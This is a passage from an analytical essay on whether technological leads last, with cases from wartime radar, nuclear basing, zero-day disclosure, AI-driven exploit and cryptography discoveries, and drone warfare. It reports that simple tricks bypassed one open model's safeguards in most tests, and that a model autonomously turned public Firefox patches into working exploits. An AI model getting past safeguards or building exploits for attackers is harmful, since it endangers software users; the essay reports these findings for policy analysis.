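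The study describes what Soviet forces might have been able to do, not what Soviet leaders intended. Its solution did not last. In February 1954, two months before the date of the full report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning and leave too little time to evacuate. The United States had to pay for protection again, putting missiles in concrete silos and, from 1960, in submarines.

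### How survivable forces reduced the value of a lead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 200 surviving missiles to deter an attack and has 800, all in silos. If its rival can destroy half of them, 400 survive. If the rival then develops a more accurate missile that can destroy 90 percent, only 80 survive, and deterrence fails. Now suppose that 300 of the 800 are on submarines that the rival can't find. The same improvement in accuracy then reduces the number of survivors from 550 to 350, which is still enough to deter an attack even though the rival's technical lead is just as large.

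Something similar happened with MIRVs. By Podvig's figures, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated despite the Soviet lead in warheads on land-based missiles. The Soviet lead in long-range missiles in 1957 is weaker evidence. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile more than a year before the United States flew one over its full range, but at first it had too few to destroy the American bombers, even if they had been badly protected.

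Survivable forces did not end the arms race, because both governments kept buying weapons they hardly needed for retaliation. These forces also depended on new technology. The United States could not have hidden such a force at sea without advances in nuclear submarines and solid-fuel missiles. A defender of racing can reasonably count those advances as a benefit of competition.

### What the cases share, and how they may mislead

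In all three cases, someone asked what an enemy could do with the same kind of weapon, and the answer changed the decision. But the decisions were very different. Britain withheld Window, although withholding it did not by itself protect anyone. Nixon gave up a weapon and kept the research into vaccines. Only the basing study was mainly about mitigation, so it is the best test of premise 3 among the three. Its first solution was useful for less than ten years. The lasting result was the practice of checking whether the force could survive an attack and paying for fixes when it could not.

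Both countries were also strong enough to be cautious. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological weapons, and Britain could keep bombing Germany without Window, though with terrible losses among its crews. A weaker country with only one promising weapon might reasonably choose differently.

These cases are also well known partly because people use them to argue for restraint or protection. Someone who chose only opposing examples from the same war could make premise 2 look foolish. In September 1943, German aircraft used a new radio-guided bomb, the Fritz-X, to sink the Italian battleship Roma as it sailed to surrender to the Allies. Allied fighters soon made such attacks much harder, but the ship had already been lost. In February 1945, the American submarine Batfish used a receiver that picked up enemy radar signals to find and sink three Japanese submarines within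 four days. Price thinks this success alone justified the whole cost of developing and producing the receiver.

A fairer test would be to choose a set of new weapons without regard to how they turned out and count how often being first brought a lasting gain. Even then, the benefits of defense would be harder to count than visible results such as a sunken battleship, because nobody can know whether a Soviet leader would have attacked the bombers that Wohlstetter wanted to protect.

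## Software flaws and codes as a test of the argument

Software flaws allow a fairer test than the wartime cases because researchers can collect thousands of them and count how often two people found the same one. If someone else usually finds the same flaw soon, a government that keeps it secret has only a short lead, as premise 1 predicts. The lead may last for years if second discoveries are rare.

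### The choice between keeping and repairing

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, and so has had zero days to repair. A government that finds one can tell the maker, who then repairs it for every user, including the government's enemies. Or the government can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into its enemies' computers. Hospitals and banks in its own country run the same software, so they remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

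The US National Security Agency (NSA) both spies on foreign communications and helps to protect American ones. It has long assumed that some flaws are so hard to find or exploit that only the agency can use them, an idea known as "nobody but us". Leaving such a flaw open would then pose no risk to Americans. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit.

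American agencies settle these cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to notify the company or keep the flaw for intelligence and other operations (MDL, 2017, *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*). The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. According to Inside Privacy, the NSA runs the secretariat, so an agency with much to gain from keeping flaws also manages the process.

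Governments lose useful capabilities when they disclose software flaws. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by having flaws repaired. A flaw kept secret can also serve defense, for example by letting an agency read a rival's attack plans.

The right choice depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. If a rival could do 100 units of harm with it and has a 5 percent chance of finding it this year, the expected harm from keeping it secret is 5 units, so intelligence worth 6 units would justify the risk. If the chance is 50 percent, the intelligence must be worth more than 50 units.

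### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the chance that others will find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, examined a stockpile of zero-days dating from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, others had found about 5.7 percent of them after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. If 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws had been found each year, the total after 14 years would have been 56 percent, so the flaws that survived longest may have been harder to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk in the first 90 days below 1 percent and the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years.

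*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

Their first version, three months earlier, gave higher rates, reaching 19.6 percent for 2016. They then found that many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. When they corrected the figures, they also removed a thought experiment about intelligence agencies. The earlier abstract had suggested that flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

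The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. The RAND figure of 5.7 percent covers one year, while the 12.7 percent figure covers all the duplicates on record. The RAND flaws also came from a stockpile that someone had chosen to keep, and such flaws are probably harder to find than those outsiders report to companies. Lawfare points out that RAND's small data set shows how often a flaw becomes public, but not how often a foreign spy agency finds one and keeps quiet, which is what the NSA most needs to know.

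Even the lower rate is a problem for an agency with many secrets. If each flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, then

chance that others find at least one = 1 − 0.943^*N*

for a stockpile of *N* flaws. With 12 flaws, the chance is about 50 percent, and with 50 flaws it is 95 percent. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his group found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly.

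Still, the RAND study is some evidence against premise 1. The flaws it examined stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, a far longer lead than the seven months between American and Chinese AI models. The "nobody but us" assumption was often reasonable for well-hidden flaws, at least before AI could search for them.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chromium and Firefox, concluded that finding and repairing flaws clearly makes it harder for attackers to find any. This supports premise 3, because repairs would achieve little if software had an endless supply of flaws that were equally easy to find.

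### EternalBlue

"Nobody but us" can also fail when someone steals the secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of the NSA's top-secret attack tools. Dark Reading (2017) names the leak as a main reason for the public pressure to make the disclosure process more open. In April 2017, the group released EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly kept secret for more than five years.

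WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, NotPetya, which they attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

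Much as Meselson had feared with anthrax, a rich country had developed a weapon that poorer ones could then use almost for free. But the flaw had also given the NSA years of access to foreign computers. Outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the harm because the intelligence remains secret. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in the leak and found that others had already discovered only one, while the other four seem to have stayed secret until the theft. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because nobody outside the agency knows how large its stockpile was.

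Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. Users had 59 days to install it before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many had not installed it by either date. NotPetya could also spread in other ways, so it reached some patched computers. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication of the charter that November to concern over these stolen tools.

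### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic faced a choice like the government's, but over thousands of flaws at once. Anthropic employees Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. They write that the company expected other models to gain the same ability. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, through Project Glasswing.

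The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This directly applies the argument for mitigation, because Anthropic used a temporary lead to find weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. However, the figure is for flaws found, not flaws repaired. For each flaw, a programmer still has to write and test a repair, and users have to install it.

The head start was short. In August, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits by itself. Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so it may not quite match Mythos Preview, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough.

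Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an outside nonprofit, SaferAI, also found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received. Z.ai can add protections to its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

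Defenders can download the weights as well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate this benefit, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.

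### When a repair points to the flaw

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public source code before it sends the new version to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Attackers could always study these changes to find the flaw in the version people were still using, but doing so used to take rare skill and a lot of time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), with four colleagues at Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. They gave the model a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. After one opening instruction, it worked alone. Its goal was to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded, which could expose saved passwords.

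GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions it tried, for about $1,000 each. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* ("Open Model Turns Patches into Exploits") that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Anyone with the model and $1,000 could therefore probably have attacked an up-to-date Firefox throughout those roughly 40 days.

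The result also bears on how often others find the same flaw. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) ("GLM 5.3 Turns Fixes into Vulnerabilities"), a report on a Russian Linux site, each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model found anew every time. The six attempts all came from one model, so they aren't independent discoveries and can't replace the 5.7 percent figure. But anyone can download this model, so a flaw that it finds in two days is unlikely to qualify as "nobody but us".

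Mozilla closed the hole on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. A published repair can therefore put users in more danger for a short time. Roughly,

days of exposure = days until the user has the update − days attackers need to build the attack

If users receive an update 14 days after the repair is published, they are safe when attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, but exposed for 12 days if AI cuts that time to two. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, as Epoch AI recommends. Leaving flaws unrepaired would not help, since GLM-5.3 could also find unpublished flaws.

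Good engineering still makes software harder to attack. The same experiment failed against Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt, a hundred times the cost of one successful attack on Firefox. A better model might succeed, but an attacker who spends that much and fails has a reason to choose another target.

### Weaknesses in the codes themselves

A programmer can correct a flaw in a browser, but a flaw in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, can be much more serious because engineers may have to replace the code in every device that uses it.

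Much of the internet relies on *public-key* cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly over an open line. It uses calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. For instance, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is extremely difficult. RSA, one of the two main methods, depends on this problem. The other uses elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one yet, and engineers were already planning to replace them with *post-quantum* methods based on different mathematics.

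On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the American post-quantum standards.

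Two competing companies made this kind of discovery within a few months, though they did not say whether they had found the same weakness. This is strong evidence against assuming that a third could not do it too. Anthropic and OpenAI drew the same conclusion, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The "nobody but us" approach may have worked here for years. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, since it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did know, AI has revealed a secret that human mathematicians elsewhere had failed to uncover.

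The government chose a middle course between keeping the flaw secret and disclosing it. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They urged industry to upgrade quickly but did not name the methods at risk. This partial disclosure lets everyone start the repair without telling attackers how to exploit the weakness. It may also leave the NSA able to read foreign messages that still use the old codes, if the weakness is practical enough, although the agency has not said so.

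Secrecy of this kind is hard to maintain. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA wanted people to stop using and concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He may be wrong, but he was inferring a weakness from the government's advice, as GLM-5.3 did from Mozilla's repairs. Other people, lacking an explanation, spread rumors. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value, Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

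Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing carried little risk because nobody had yet built anything that depended on HAWK.

### Trying to keep the lead

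The NSA is considering ways to control such discoveries. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the agency may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and a "first look" at any significant finding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October.

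OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the government's right to decide because the government has a strong interest in encryption. There is a sensible case for this, since an unreleased American model might find an attack long before anyone else could, and publishing the attack too early would harm people who had not yet switched. Limits on what customers can do with commercial models would also hinder attackers who have no good model of their own.

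But the limits would not bind a laboratory in China. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Many researchers at American companies are foreigners who could not easily get a clearance, so the rule might shut them out of their own work. A pause also delays the warning to defenders. If Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, a pause could use up most of the time the United States has to look for weaknesses before its rival can find them.

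The agency's two jobs, offense and defense, make the problem harder. It could use a first look at a software flaw to warn the public sooner, or it could keep a useful flaw for itself. Soghoian said that one never knows whether its offensive or defensive side is making the decisions.

### How long the repair takes

Attackers can use a new method as soon as they have it, while replacing cryptography takes years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order this year moved the federal deadline for switching to post-quantum methods from 2035 to 2030. Google aims for 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI want to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they planned.

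If China's lag in general AI ability applied here too, a Chinese laboratory might make similar discoveries about seven months after the December announcement, in July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would just have finished their repairs, but Google might need up to two and a half more years, and some federal systems up to three and a half. The Chinese discoveries could come earlier, because the Americans made theirs before announcing them, or later, if the work needs more computing power than Chinese laboratories can spare. Either way, the American lead will probably end before all the repairs are finished.

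Rushing to adopt new codes could shut down the systems they are meant to protect. Some older equipment can't accept new codes, so its owners must replace it, and small hospitals and utilities may lack the money or staff. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, when engineers had to correct how computers stored dates, but without the years of planning and testing.

The replacements might not stay secure forever either. On 30 November, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new American standards. The company found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The US standards agency, NIST, remains confident in them, and outside cryptographers consider the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Johnson (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic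 cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that this research is separate from the secret findings.

Because new weaknesses may appear, the NSA's advice emphasizes *crypto-agility*, which means knowing where an organization uses each code and being able to replace it quickly. An agile bank might need months instead of years for its next switch. That ability would still be useful even if one of the new standards failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this is close to the best time for AI to have become good at code-breaking, since the world is already changing its codes and can still test the new ones. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

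Even a perfect switch to new codes cannot protect messages that a rival has already collected, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. Suppose an embassy takes four years to change its codes, its messages must stay secret for ten years, and a rival learns to break the old codes in year eight. A message sent on the last day of the old system should stay secret until year 14, but the rival can read it six years early. If the embassy switches in one year instead, the last old message must stay secret until year 11. The rival can still read it three years early, but the embassy will have sent far fewer messages in the old code.

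## Drones and AI targeting in current wars

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on cheap drones that either side can build from commercial parts, and soldiers have sometimes found ways to counter new weapons within weeks. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 was much less equal. The two wars show how much a technological lead helps against a well-matched opponent and against a weaker one.

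### Attack drones and jamming

In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian troops used Mavic camera drones from the Chinese company DJI to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometers away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers that drowned out the radio link between drone and pilot, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and better antennas. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a field study for the French research institute Ifri, traces later developments.

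Early in 2023, Ukraine introduced first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry an explosive. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Russia was behind at first but raised production quickly, and Ukrainian positions were soon taking more FPV hits every day. Over the same year, jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms.

The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group, cites an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones never reach their targets, so each hit takes two and a half to five drones on average. Ukraine could sustain these losses because it made more than two million drones in 2024. Drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties at the front in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025.

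Jamming did more harm to Excalibur, a much more expensive American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, so gunners needed about twelve times as many shells for the same number of hits. Russia took away most of the shell's advantage without having to build an equivalent.

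### Drones on a cable

Radio jamming has no effect on a fiber-optic drone, because the pilot's commands and a clear picture from the camera travel through a thin glass cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. It can fly behind hills and into buildings without losing contact. But the spool makes the drone slower and easier to shoot down, and the fiber shines in sunlight, which can lead the enemy back to the pilot.

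Accounts differ on who first used fiber-optic drones. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but had trouble producing them in quantity, and that Russia saw the technology and expanded production from November 2024. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* dates the first Russian use to the spring of 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) credits Russian volunteers with the innovation and dates the first large-scale use to August 2024 in Kursk, a Russian region that Ukrainian troops had just entered.

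On 31 December 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence chief called Russia's fiber-optic drones "a huge problem for us", according to RFE/RL's *The New Drones Boosting Russia's Advances On The Battlefield In Ukraine*. One experienced Ukrainian team received its first fiber-optic drones toward the end of that winter, and in March a drone commander estimated that only one unit in ten used them effectively. Production surged from the middle of 2025, and within months Ukraine had approved more than 80 of its own designs, the Atlantic Council reports. In August 2025, Ukraine's commander-in-chief still conceded that Russia was ahead in both quantity and range of use, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025). Russia's lead therefore lasted about six months if catching up means having a few good units, and more than a year if it means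 matching Russia's numbers.

During that time, Russian drones watched every supply route into the part of Kursk that Ukraine held, and Ukrainian soldiers told the Kyiv Independent that this helped make their position untenable. Russia recovered almost all the territory in the spring of 2025, and Ukraine did not retake it after getting its own cable drones. This counts against a strict version of premise 2, although Russia also had more troops, including North Koreans.

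The cable drones are also a problem for premise 3. Both armies had invested heavily in jammers during 2024, and these lost part of their value within months, though they still work against ordinary radio drones. Simpler defenses partly replaced the lost protection. Troops hung nets over whole roads, but some Russian pilots flew their drones underneath. Ukrainian units also set up rotating barbed wire to cut the fibers, and used microphones and infrared lights to detect drones about a kilometer away.

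### AI in the last stretch of flight

Software can also get around jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and a program on the drone follows it in the camera image and steers toward it even if the radio link fails. Russian engineers turned to cables partly because such programs were often less reliable than a good pilot and needed expensive hardware. But both sides kept developing the programs. By late 2023, Russia's Lancet attack drones carried Nvidia computing modules for recognizing targets, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. A year later, Ukraine had ordered 3,000 drones with machine vision, and another 10,000 were to follow.

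Kostiuk and colleagues found that most AI at the front does narrow jobs, while people keep control of decisions to kill. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, searches drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

The most promising recent case is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of 150 kilometers. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) says it costs less than $10,000 to produce. Russian officials say they first saw Ukraine use it in March 2026. In May, *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) cited Russian military bloggers who credited the Hornet's AI and Starlink satellite connection for its ability to fly through jamming. One of them thought Russia was unlikely to adapt within six to twelve months. If this blogger's guess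 is right, the advantage will have lasted at least 8 to 14 months from March.

Russian forces gained 2.9 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier. The Hornet can explain only part of this, because it appeared late in the period. The Institute for the Study of War also credits better Ukrainian planning, attacks on Russian air defenses and drone crews, and SpaceX's 1 February cutoff of Russian Starlink users. Russia could copy a drone, but it would have needed its own satellite network to match the advantage the cutoff gave Ukraine.

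### Cheap drones against expensive missiles

Behind the front, the main threat is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometers and explodes on its target. Russia began using it in 2022. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 and an S-300 interceptor missile about $1.3 million, so the missile costs 26 to 65 times as much as the drone it shoots down.

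The problem grew as Russia produced more drones. On 7 September 2025, Russia launched 805 Shaheds and decoys, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Firing one S-300 missile at each would have cost more than $1 billion. Three days later, 19 Russian drones entered Poland, and Dutch F-35s fired missiles worth nearly $2 million each at decoys worth $10,000.

Ukraine gradually built a cheaper system from microphones that listen for engines, mobile gun crews and *interceptor drones*, which chase and destroy other drones. In 2023, Ukrainian units modified FPV drones to ram Russian reconnaissance drones. By 2025, Ukraine was also using cheap interceptors against Shaheds, and Kostiuk and colleagues judge that the costs of attack and defense had become roughly equal.

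Russia adapted to interceptors too. From late 2024, it fitted some drones with jammers and cameras to protect them, and by September 2025 it was mass-producing a reconnaissance drone that senses an approaching interceptor and dodges automatically. To use invented numbers, if an interceptor costs $5,000 and hits 50% of the time, Ukraine spends an average of $10,000 to destroy a Shahed. If dodging cuts the hit rate to 25%, Ukraine spends $20,000, which is as much as the cheapest Shahed costs but still far less than it would spend using missiles.

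### How long the advantages lasted

Tactics can lose their advantage even faster than weapons. In October 2025, Russian armored vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine switched many drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russia's gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month, the journalist David Axe reports for CEPA, a Washington think tank. But the fog had already helped Russia break into the city of Pokrovsk, which it still held the following spring.

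| Advantage | Began | Wore off | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's FPV drones | Early 2023 | Russian FPV attacks intensified during 2023 | Less than a year |
| Ukraine's interceptors against reconnaissance drones | 2023 | Russia began adding protection in late 2024 | 1 to 2 years, then weaker |
| Russia's fiber-optic drones | August 2024 | First good Ukrainian units in early 2025, larger numbers later | 6 months to over a year |
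| Russian attacks in fog | October 2025 | December 2025 | 2 months |

General estimates are often shorter. The Strategist says new battlefield technology needed replacing after about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025, though it gives no source for the figures. In the summer of 2025, the drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated two weeks to three months. These figures probably include small changes, such as a new radio frequency. Fiber-optic drones gave Russia an advantage for much longer, because Ukraine had to find cable, build larger drones and train pilots.

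Having the idea first was not enough either. If Kostiuk and colleagues are right about Ukraine's early experiments with cables, the side that learned to mass-produce them got most of the benefit, as adoption capacity theory would predict. A country can also waste a lead through slow paperwork. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian volunteer organization, told The Strategist that her group needed nine months to certify a mobile drone-repair workshop, even though it had written the criteria itself.

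Ukraine's clearest lasting gain is at sea. In 2022 it started attacking Russian warships with explosive unmanned boats. Together with missiles and aerial drones, these boats have disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's prewar Black Sea Fleet. The fleet moved its main ships from Crimea east to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine could reopen some of its grain routes. Russia would gain less by copying the boats because Ukraine has hardly any large warships to sink, although Russia could use them against merchant ships. A lead can therefore last even after the other side has an equivalent weapon, if the two sides have different targets to protect.

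Leads might also last longer in peacetime. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers recover each other's wrecked drones every day, and both armies buy many of their parts from China. An American or Chinese planner, by contrast, may not see a rival's secret weapon until a war begins.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

Against Iran, the United States could choose when to start the war and could use its advantages immediately. Maven, which began as a program for analyzing drone video, is now a system supplied by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In the war, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

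A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but planners had probably prepared many of them before the war, so the average doesn't show how long it took to find and check each one. Careful checks are also possible at that pace. If each check took an hour, 42 analysts working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day. The danger is that, with so many targets, even a small error rate produces many mistaken strikes. If 1 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong, ten strikes hit the wrong place.

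An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

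These explanations can all be partly true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a human officer who relied on the same database could approve the strike in good faith. This is one reason Danzig has doubts about keeping a human in the loop. The case would support premise 4 if investigators found that commanders skipped checks to move faster, but much less if the same outdated record would have misled a slower planning team.

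The United States has won quickly against weaker armies before. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites the swift defeat of Iraq's regular forces in 2003, but also the insurgency that followed, which better weapons did not solve. Likewise, the number of targets attacked in Iran does not measure what the United States gained. The same article notes that experts had called hypersonic missiles revolutionary, but Ukraine intercepted many of those that Russia fired, and the rest did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

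Iran was weaker but could still strike back. Ifri's *Toward Space-Based Intelligence for All?* (2026) notes that Iran was effective at identifying targets and hitting them precisely that spring. Its Shahed drones also strained expensive air defenses. An American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much as a Shahed. As a result, Ukraine's experience with Shaheds became valuable to other countries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian experts were shooting down Shaheds across the Middle East, according to a headline from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

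### Aircraft in the open

Drones have also made Wohlstetter's old worry that bombers could be destroyed on the ground more urgent. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Many of the aircraft hit were large bombers parked in the open.

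Ukraine would find it hard to repeat the surprise, since Russia can now search trucks and guard its bases more closely. But the damage will last much longer than that advantage, because Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers it lost. Simple protection might have prevented much of the damage, since even a light roof or a strong net can keep a small drone from exploding directly on an aircraft.

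China has invested heavily in such protection. The Hudson Institute's *Concrete Sky* (2025) estimates that China has more than doubled its aircraft shelters since the early 2010s, to over 3,000. More than 800 of these are *hardened*, meaning that they are built with thick concrete or similar material to withstand blasts. Over the same period, the United States added only two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, not counting bases in South Korea. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese total covers the whole country, while the American figures cover only additions in one region. Still, the difference is large in the area where a war over Taiwan would probably take place.

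Even light shelters help by hiding the aircraft. If 20 fighters stand in the open, an attacker with 20 missiles that never miss can destroy all of them. If the fighters are hidden among 60 identical closed shelters, the same missiles destroy about seven on average. To be sure of destroying all 20, the attacker needs 60 missiles or intelligence on which shelters are occupied.

In 1991, American aircraft broke open many hardened Iraqi shelters with laser-guided bombs. Breaking one open takes a heavy, accurate weapon, so a small drone is not enough.

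### How wars spread military AI

Other countries learn from these wars without fighting in them. UNN's *The French command has recognized the war in Ukraine* reports that the French army has shown its own fiber-optic drones, based on lessons from Ukraine. Iran supplied Shahed designs to Russia, saw how they performed in Ukraine, and used the lessons to improve weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian Shahed factory, where they may learn to build the drones at home.

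Ukraine lets partners train AI models on its battlefield data in return for faster development of its own systems, The Insider reports. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Russia and China are also collecting such data to train their models. Hegseth's memorandum treats America's two decades of combat data as an advantage, but that advantage may shrink as other countries gain access to combat data, especially since little of America's comes from fighting an enemy with millions of drones.

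*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that it is "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. The evidence is stronger for drones and the skill of using them than for AI itself. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones, but the attacks had increased before those reports, and the cartels have so far gained human skill rather than AI. Some of this technology would have spread without any war, because anyone could already buy a camera drone.

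It is much less certain whether the spread makes a war between great powers more likely, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats the question as open. Governments that see cheap drones succeed may rush to build more than their rivals, and may be afraid to wait if they think drones give an advantage to whoever attacks first. But in Ukraine, drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on large armored attacks, which could make an invasion less tempting. Much of the new spending on autonomous weapons might also have happened anyway.

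## Using a lead to prepare defenses

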